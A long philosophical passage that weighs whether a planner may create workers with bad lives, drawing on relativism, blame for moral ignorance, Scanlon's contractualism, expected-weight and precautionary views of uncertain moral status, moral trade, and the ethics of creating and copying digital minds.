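If morality rests on a group's agreement, one member can't rewrite it alone. But a planner that creates the other members can come close, for example by designing workers who sincerely accept their place, so that everyone intends to keep to the same arrangement. One objection is that an agreement doesn't bind people who made it under duress or from a position of unfair weakness. Harman says that this principle is itself part of our agreement, not independent of all agreements. If so, the planner could design workers who don't accept the principle.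 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an agreement between a powerful few and everyone else could have real moral authority. An agreement with workers whom the planner designed to accept it seems to have even less authority.

Some relativists deal with this by limiting which moralities can be true. Wong thinks morality exists to promote cooperation and help people flourish, so any true morality must contain some form of reciprocity, in which people return good for good. David Copp holds that a moral code is justified in a society only if it would be rational for the society to choose it, which depends largely on basic needs that all societies share. Any such code would have to help people meet their needs for physical survival, self-respect and friendship. Within these limits, different societies may still have different true moralities.

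Such limits would rule out most standards that a planner might invent for its own convenience. An arrangement in which workers give their labour and get lives at -3 in return is a poor example of reciprocity. But a relativist who accepts the limits can no longer claim that the planner's standard is final, which is the claim the planner needed, because facts about needs and cooperation can defeat a standard whatever its holder thinks. The planner could reply that the workers don't belong to the society in question, which takes the argument back to who counts.

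### Whether agony is bad regardless of anyone's standard

Many people will object that agony is bad because of what it is like, whatever anyone values. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Thomas Nagel both defended views of this kind. Parfit argued that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony. If reasons depended only on what people care about, someone who didn't care about their future agony, even after thinking clearly about all the facts, would have no reason to avoid it, which Parfit found impossible to believe.

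His best-known example is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Street defended the possibility that such a man makes no mistake, but distinguished two ways of understanding him. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, describes the version in which he is indifferent only to Tuesdays that are still in the future. When Tuesday begins at midnight, his preferences change, and he bitterly regrets having arranged an agonising operation for that day. Street observes that this man is at war with himself, since his earlier selves plot to make the Tuesday self suffer. On the other reading, he doesn't mind the operation even while it is happening.

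In the first version, the earlier selves are in much the same position as the planner. They move suffering from days they count to a day they don't, and the self who suffers objects. Street's theory may imply that the man on Monday has no reason to cancel the operation. But on Tuesday he has a very strong reason to want it to stop, and his indifference on Monday doesn't weaken that reason.

Parfit's argument is about a person's own agony, so it doesn't by itself show that the planner has a reason to care about its workers. Nagel's argument covers other people. When I am in severe pain, I think there is a reason for it to stop because of how it feels, not because it is mine. If so, the same feeling in someone else is equally bad, and anyone who can stop it has a reason to do so. A Humean like Street would question whether the reason comes from how the pain feels, since it might come from my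 aversion to the pain. A coherent planner may have no aversion to pain in others.

This dispute is unresolved, but on either view a worker's agony can be bad for the worker without being bad by the planner's standard. For Nagel, the agony is bad because of how it feels. For Street, it is bad for the worker because the worker hates it. The planner may lack a reason to care, as the beings from space do, but the agony would still be bad for the worker.

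The two views can lead to different conclusions if the planner designs workers who feel agony and don't mind it. On Street's view, there might be nothing bad for the workers about the agony, while a follower of Parfit or Nagel could say that it is still bad. Testing intuitions on such a case is hard, because a sensation nobody minded might not count as agony.

A relativist can still reply that the objection begs the question, since it assumes that some things are bad independently of any standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a better version of the objection, that we may have more reason to believe certain acts are objectively wrong than to accept any argument for relativism. That seems a fair way to weigh Harman's argument, which depends on a disputed theory of reasons. Philippa Foot thought some moral truths are objective, including the wrongness of the Nazi attempt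 to exterminate the Jews, but allowed that others might be true only relative to a society's standards.

### Whether sincere ignorance is an excuse

If the planner did wrong, someone might still say that it isn't to blame. A justification shows that an act was permissible, while an excuse removes or reduces the blame for an act that was wrong. Someone who stirs poison into a friend's coffee has an excuse if they had every reason to think it was sugar. A planner that believed on good evidence that its workers couldn't feel pain would also have an excuse. It is less clear whether a planner can be excused if it knows that its workers suffer but sincerely thinks that their suffering doesn't matter.

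The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant. That requires an earlier failure for which they are also to blame, such as not bothering to check. If that failure also came from ignorance, the same question arises again. So they are to blame only if their ignorance traces back to something they knew was wrong when they did it. Rosen's example is an ancient Hittite lord who owns slaves in a world where hardly anyone has ever questioned slavery. Rosen concludes that the lord isn't to blame, because he could not have recognised his failure to question slavery as neglect. Michael Zimmerman uses a similar argument to show that people are to blame much less often than we suppose.

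If the argument is sound, a planner with deeply mistaken values might be blameless for a great deal of suffering, while one who half suspected the truth and went ahead would be to blame. We usually think worse of someone who acts against their conscience, so the difference isn't absurd. But it also means that a planner could escape blame because it never developed a conscience about its workers.

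Elizabeth Harman rejects the comparison between moral and factual ignorance. Someone who mistakes poison for sugar may care about her friend as much as she should. But Harman thinks that many people who know exactly what they are doing to their victims and believe it permissible are to blame, even if they handled their evidence responsibly and formed their false moral beliefs sincerely. Her view fits the common idea that blame responds to ill will or lack of concern. A planner that records -3 a hundred times and multiplies each entry by zero shows its lack of concern unusually explicitly. Rosen could reply that caring about the wrong things may itself be nobody's fault, particularly if the planner's makers or upbringing gave it those values.

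Michele Moody-Adams doubts that sincere moral ignorance is as common as people who offer it as an excuse assume. She argues that some ignorance is affected, meaning that people choose not to know what they could and should know. They may avoid asking about a profitable practice, or refuse to consider that it might be wrong because everyone around them accepts it. A slaveholder, for example, could ask the people he enslaves what slavery is like. Moody-Adams thinks we should be slow to conclude that a culture has made its members unable to see what is wrong with their customs.

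Whether the planner is excused therefore depends a good deal on how it came to give its workers no weight. If it kept them out of sight, commissioned no study of their welfare and dismissed their complaints unread, it resembles the participants who wouldn't click a free button to see what their choice did to someone else. If it looked carefully, listened to the workers and still couldn't see why their pain should matter, Rosen's argument is stronger. Even then, the excuse covers only what the planner has already done and doesn't permit it to create another hundred workers.

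## Ways of accounting that do not rest on the planner's standard alone

Before the planner creates another hundred workers, other people could ask it to change how it draws up its account. They could ask it to justify the plan to each worker, weight each worker by the chance that the worker counts morally, bargain with people who hold different values, or avoid creating beings whose moral status is in doubt. Each of these changes would take some, but not all, of the decision away from the planner.

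### Justifying the plan to each worker

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry explains that people can object to a principle only on their own behalf. We compare their objections one by one, so a large number of small objections can't together outweigh one large objection. This is how Scanlon respects the separateness of persons.

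The workforce is an awkward case for a method that compares individual complaints. Each worker gets a life at -3 if the planner goes ahead, and each beneficiary goes without +5 if it doesn't. If complaints are measured by welfare alone, a beneficiary has the largest one, and it makes no difference that there are 100 workers. A method meant to protect individuals from being outweighed by totals would then permit a plan whose total welfare is -250 when everyone is counted.

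Scanlon can avoid this result because he doesn't limit reasons to amounts of welfare. Two principles might impose the same burden on someone, one because of her race and the other at random, and she could reasonably reject the first because of what it implies about her standing as a person. A worker could likewise object that the planner made her to use her, and that her whole life is bad while the beneficiaries would only miss out on an improvement. These objections seem strong, but we can no longer measure their strength by adding up welfare, and the planner may well disagree.

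The verdict is clearer if the planner could use the machine described earlier, which gives each beneficiary +4 and makes nobody suffer. Choosing the machine leaves each beneficiary 1 point worse off than choosing the workforce would, while choosing the workforce leaves each worker 3 points worse off. Even if there were 1,000 beneficiaries, none of them would have a complaint as large as a worker's. A utilitarian would still choose the workforce in that case, because its total is 5,000 - 300 = 4,700, compared with 4,000 for the machine.

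Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) helps explain what a complaint adds to an entry in an account. If a man is standing on your foot, you could tell him that your pain is bad and that he can end it, which gives him the kind of reason any bystander might have. You could also demand that he get off, because you have the authority to do so, and then he is answerable to you. The planner's entry of -3 records the worker's pain but not the worker's authority to object. Digging wells for a village might offset the entry, but it wouldn't answer the worker's demand.

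#### Who can ask for a justification

Scanlon bases the duty to justify ourselves on people's capacity to assess reasons. This would include workers who have that capacity, whatever they are made of, but exclude those who could suffer but not assess reasons, as it excludes animals. Scanlon suggests two ways to account for animals. Contractualism might cover only what we owe to other persons, leaving our duties to animals to another part of morality, or a trustee could consider proposed principles on an animal's behalf.

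Utilitarians object that the second suggestion is too indirect, since torturing an animal is wrong because it hurts the animal rather than because of what a trustee would say. Elmore (2021), in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, also thinks that contractualism gives an unnatural account of our duties to animals, and instead bases them on our relationships with animals and the capacities that make those relationships possible. In practice, someone would also have to appoint the workforce's trustee, and a trustee whom the planner chose and could dismiss would offer little protection.

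It matters less that the workers don't exist yet, because Scanlon's test doesn't require an actual bargain. The people who could reject a principle may live in the future. Someone who builds a power plant that will leak radiation can ask now what objections its future victims could raise. The planner can do the same for its workers. If it creates them at -3, they will be able to object that their lives are bad for them.

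Workers at +1 raise the non-identity problem again, because no other plan would have given any of them a better life. One reply is that the planner shows too little respect for its future workers, whoever they turn out to be, but it is hard to state this as a complaint that an actual worker could make. Parfit would instead let existing people object on impartial grounds, because they have reason to care how well future lives go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this could make the theory converge with rule consequentialism and lose what made it distinctive.

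A planner might also try to justify its plan in advance by holding a lottery. If it creates 1,000 beings and draws lots so that 900 live at +3 and 100 at -3, each being's expected welfare is +2.4. That looks acceptable before the draw, but the 100 losers have a strong complaint afterwards. In 1998 Scanlon favoured judging principles by how people's lives actually turn out. This approach seems to rule out even careful driving, which is bound to kill somebody in a large city. Most contractualists, including Scanlon, now consider people's prospects in advance, either alone or together with the outcome.

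Many people would let a city's ambulances speed even though this will kill some pedestrians, but would still let a driver brake for a pedestrian she can see. So it may matter whether the planner can still help the losers after the draw. Also, before anyone exists, the planner can consider only types of people, so it is unclear to whom it could justify the lottery. The planner cannot appeal to a lottery at all in the case of the original workforce, because every worker is certain to live at -3.

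Contractualism also assumes that people want to be able to justify themselves to others. It doesn't try to show, from outside morality, what makes a rejection reasonable. A planner with no interest in what its workers could accept can understand Scanlon's argument and remain unmoved.

### Weighting each worker by the chance that it counts

A planner that isn't sure whether its workers count could multiply each worker's loss by the probability that they do. If that probability is p, the expected account is

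E[A] = (10 × 1 × 5) + (100 × p × -3) = 50 - 300p

This is zero when p is 1/6, or about 17%, so the plan fails this test when p is any higher. The philosopher Jeff Sebo calls this method the expected weight view in *The Moral Circle* (2025). *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reviews that book together with two others.

The arithmetic is the same as for a planner that gives each worker a reduced weight w. But w reflects how much the planner cares about its workers, while p is its estimate of the chance that they count fully, which evidence or argument could change. With w or p at a tenth, both planners record +20, but for the second the true total is -250 if the workers count and +50 if they don't. Workers of the same design probably all count or all don't, so creating more of them wouldn't average out the risk.

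The planner should also compare the workforce with its other options. The machine gives a guaranteed +40, so the workforce is better only if 50 - 300p is more than 40, which means p must be below 1/30.

| Probability p that the workers count | Expected account of the workforce | Account of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50 | +40 |
| 1/30 | +40 | +40 |
| 1/10 | +20 | +40 |
| 1/6 | 0 | +40 |
| 1/2 | -100 | +40 |

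A planner that put p at 10% might find the workforce acceptable if it considered no alternative. But with the machine available, it would give up 20 points of expected value by creating the workforce.

#### Birch's precautions

The philosopher Jonathan Birch opens *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) with Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors wrongly assumed she was unconscious and carried out agonising procedures on her without sedation. He argues that assuming a being feels nothing when it does tends to be worse than the opposite mistake. He calls something a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if that evidence is rich enough to help identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. His candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs, all adult insects, and AI systems with the features that certain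 theories of consciousness require. He lists spiders and insect larvae only as priorities for investigation, because the evidence about them is still too weak.

If the workers are candidates, Birch would call it reckless or negligent to create them without considering which precautions are proportionate to the risk of suffering. He would leave that decision to a citizens' panel, which would ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies. A panel might find it proportionate to require the machine, since the beneficiaries would lose only 10 points in all and the risk of a 300-point loss would be removed. The approach has already had some practical effect, as a public report that Birch led on octopuses, crabs and their relatives appears to have changed British policy on how people may treat them.

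It is less clear how Birch's approach differs from calculating expected value. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is ordinary expected-value reasoning, because the expected loss is 10. Caution only adds something if it means giving up more than the expected loss, such as 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500, where the expected loss is 5. In the workforce case, a planner this cautious might refuse to go ahead at p = 10%, giving up a gain of 50 to avoid an expected loss of 30. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong aren't sure that Birch wants to go that far.

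They also argue that we can't decide which mistake to avoid just by appealing to "caution". John Stuart Mill thought that we should restrict someone's liberty only if we have good enough reason to believe that they would harm others, so a Millian could cautiously allow the workforce until there was better evidence of suffering. In an essay on AI moral status, Carlsmith similarly argues that someone who saves two teddy bears from a fire instead of a child makes a terrible mistake by being too generous with moral concern. When errors in both directions can do serious harm, neither choice is safe, and we need the best probabilities we can get.

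A citizens' panel would at least stop the planner from deciding alone. But Birch suggests panels of 150 to 450 people, and a group that large would probably struggle to give everyone a proper say or teach them enough of the technical material. Experts might also settle much of the question in advance by choosing which options the panel discusses. The larger problem is that humans would probably protect their own interests. Birch would allow a panel to include representatives of animals or AIs, but he doesn't require it. In the workforce case, a panel of the ten beneficiaries would be democratic in form but about as self-interested as the planner.

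#### Tiny chances and enormous numbers

Sebo argues for a much wider moral circle that could include insects, AI systems and perhaps even microbes. He doesn't choose between the expected weight view and a precautionary view, on which we should assume for practical purposes that a harm will occur if it might. On the precautionary view, we would put the workforce at -250 whenever there was a chance that the workers counted. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that Sebo means this literally, since a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to treat as a certainty.

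Multiplying by probability avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose the planner's ten beneficiaries get their +5 each from a process that kills microbes, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that each microbe counts fully and loses 3. The expected loss exceeds the total benefit of 50 if the process kills more than about 17 million microbes. That is a tiny number of microbes, so by this reasoning a course of antibiotics could be a catastrophe. Sebo calls this kind of problem "Pascal's bugging". It is harder to dismiss for insects, because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Even if each had only a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined interests would greatly outweigh ours.

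Sebo says he is often permitted to neglect such risks and need not devote his life to the microbes in his body. He thinks we may give some priority to ourselves and those close to us, partly because we have special relationships with them and know better how to help them. He also recommends policies that benefit both humans and other beings, such as ending factory farming. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find these conclusions mild compared with his principles. One of them is tempted to conclude that humans don't deserve the priority they usually get, while the other would rather replace or qualify any principle that implies this.

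A planner could avoid the problem by ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a thousand. This seems sensible for microbes, but it would give the planner a strong incentive to argue that its workers fall just below it.

#### Whose probability it is

The planner can also misuse p without any cutoff. If it puts p at 15%, the workforce is worth +5, but at 20% it is worth -10. Nobody can yet estimate the probability that a new kind of being is conscious precisely enough to choose between 15% and 20%. The experiments on meat-eaters described earlier suggest that a planner who stands to gain may sincerely settle on the lower probability.

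It would help to ask several people with nothing to gain for their estimates, and to publish their reasons. But there may never be a test for whether the workers felt anything, so we may not be able to check these estimates the way we check a weather forecaster's, by seeing how often it rains. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong show how much even a careful author relies on judgement. For example, Birch dismisses theories on which plants are conscious as speculative, but it is not entirely clear why he takes some theories about the midbrain more seriously.

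Even a well-founded probability might not change the planner's mind. Carlsmith observes that slaveholders knew their slaves were conscious, and that many people have told him they eat meat even though they think it's wrong. The method works only for a planner that thinks it might be wrong and cares if it is. If the planner is certain that suffering like the workers' doesn't count, it will set p to zero whatever the evidence shows about their pain.

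### Trading with people who hold other values

The planner and its critics might agree on a trade without settling who is right. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals, while Paul cares about global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul becomes a vegetarian in return for Victoria giving 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the result is better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

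A critic of the workforce could make the planner a similar offer. The planner values the workforce at +50 and the machine at +40, while the critic values them at -250 and +40. Suppose the critic offers to fund something that the planner values at 30, at a cost of 30 by her own standard, if the planner uses the machine. The planner then gets 70 instead of 50, and the critic gets 10 instead of -250. No worker suffers, and the critic doesn't have to persuade the planner that the workers count.

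Trades like this have happened in politics. Before the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched Al Gore supporters in states where the result was certain with Ralph Nader supporters in states where it was close. By swapping votes, they could help Gore in the close states and still raise Nader's share of the national vote. Ord also imagines two colleagues who plan to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns on gun control, and agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Unlike the people in these examples, the workers have no vote or money to offer, so they depend on the critic caring about them and being able to give the planner what it wants in return.

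Moral trade can make things worse for beings that neither side counts. One planner might offer land for a workforce, and another might give the workforce's products in return. Both planners would gain by their own standards, but the trade would create 100 workers who live at -3. Ord leaves most questions about harm to outsiders until the end of his paper and measures the gains by the views of the people who trade.

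He also measures them from a default, which is what would happen without a trade. This raises what he calls a problem of counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul wasn't about to become a vegetarian anyway, and even Paul may not know. Likewise, the planner's critic has to believe that the planner would have created the workforce.

A ruthless planner could exploit this with a threat. Suppose it has no use for workers, but announces that it will create 100 of them at -3 unless the critic gives it something worth 100 to her. If she refused and the planner carried out the threat, the outcome would be 300 worse by her standard, so she might give in. Both would then be better off than in the threatened outcome, but the critic would be 100 worse off than if the planner had made no threat. The planner would also learn that it can gain by threatening to harm beings it doesn't count.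 She could announce that she never gives in to threats, which would remove the incentive if the planner believed her. If it didn't, the workers would suffer as a result of her refusal.

Measuring from a default that excludes threats would help, but someone has to decide what counts as a threat. A planner that has always wanted a workforce may sincerely regard payment for giving it up as fair compensation, while the workers might see it as ransom.

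Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider basing the weights on what different parties could get by bargaining. They warn that this comes dangerously close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their power. They also think a compromise could serve both sides very well if there were enough wealth to share. In their example, digital minds get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. Giving these minds 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01% would be almost as good as possible for someone who wants the greatest total welfare. It might also be over 90% as good as possible for humans, provided the minds make the world vastly richer. Such a compromise protects humans only if it lasts, and humans may have little power to enforce it later.

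### Not creating beings of doubtful status

The planner could avoid estimating p by never creating workers whose status was in doubt. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) recommend such a limit for AI in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. Under their Excluded Middle Policy, if we become able to build AIs whose moral status is reasonably disputable, we should consider creating only AIs whose status is clear one way or the other.

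They imagine a machine that says "ow!" when someone hits its toe and professes love for its friends, while the best experts disagree about whether it feels anything. If people wrongly decide that it feels nothing, they might enslave and kill conscious beings without realising it. They might also make the opposite mistake and sacrifice real human interests for machines that have no interests. The policy avoids both dangers.

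In the planner's account, the policy allows only values of p close to 0 or 1. If the workers clearly can't feel or want anything, the planner may create them and record +50. If they clearly matter as much as people do, it has to record -250. For values of p in between, it should choose the machine or leave its beneficiaries without the +5. Unlike Birch's approach, the policy doesn't require anyone to work out which precautions are proportionate for a being that might not need any.

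Schwitzgebel and Garza also want an AI's appearance to match its moral status, so that users don't neglect a conscious system because it looks like a box or risk their lives for a cute robot that feels nothing. Under this rule, the planner could not give suffering workers blank faces and cheerful voices to keep the beneficiaries from worrying.

The policy rules out creating beings of doubtful status whose lives might have been very good, and a planner that follows it might lose business to one that doesn't. The main difficulty, though, is deciding when a being's status is clear. Respectable theories of consciousness range from the view that everything is conscious to the view that only mature humans are, and only in their more reflective moments. If every theory creates a reasonable doubt, the policy might forbid creating almost any sophisticated AI. But if the planner may dismiss the theories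 it finds implausible, it can declare that its workers clearly don't count.

A clear status doesn't guarantee good treatment either. A planner could create workers whom everyone knows to be conscious and still leave them at -3. Schwitzgebel and Garza have a separate argument against this. They hold that someone who creates a humanlike being and chooses many of its features takes on duties like those of a parent, or even of a god, and owes that being more than they would owe a stranger. Recording the workers' suffering accurately would not be enough to meet those duties. The planner would have to give them a fair chance of a satisfactory life, or not create them.

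### When the planner can copy beings cheaply

A natural way to protect beings with clear status is to give each one an equal vote or an equal share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom warn that digital minds could overwhelm such a system, because copying software is much faster than raising children. If every mind received the same basic income, a rapidly growing digital population could push the payment below what a human needs to survive. It could also outvote humans on taxes and property.

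Schwitzgebel and Garza give a stranger example. An AI splits into a million people on 1 November, and each collects unemployment benefit. They all vote the next day. On 3 November they merge back into one being, which now has a million payments and has probably elected the government it wanted.

Suppose the 100 workers and ten beneficiaries vote on whether to close the workforce. The workers win by 100 to 10. But if the planner first makes 91 copies of a beneficiary who votes against closing it, the workers lose by 101 to 100. Copies with good lives would also raise total welfare, as the 100 happy beings did.

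Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing possible limits by asking whether we would accept them for ourselves. If people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, we would probably restrict how many they had. If people could duplicate themselves, we might require them to share their vote with their copies. We might also set quotas, or make prospective parents post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs.

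Vote-sharing is meant to prevent planners from manufacturing supporters. It would stop the planner from using the 91 copies, who would share a single vote with the original beneficiary. But it could also take away most of the workers' voting power. If the planner had copied all 100 workers from one template in order to exploit them, and the same rule applied to them, they would share one vote and lose by 1 to 10.

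The planner might not need extra votes if it could design workers who vote to keep the workforce open. Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the idea of creating digital minds that reliably support protections for humans, and note that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences. They acknowledge that designing someone's consent in advance may be wrong in itself. Their proposal at least involves minds with good lives, while the planner would design its workers to accept lives at -3.

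A bond avoids some of these problems because it puts the burden on the creator and doesn't depend on how anyone votes. If raising each worker's life from -3 to zero took 3 points, and the planner had to deposit that amount for each worker, it would have to set aside 300 points to produce a gain of 50. The workforce would no longer be worth creating, even if the planner gave the workers no weight. But this works only if someone other than the planner decides what the workers need and can make the planner deposit the points.
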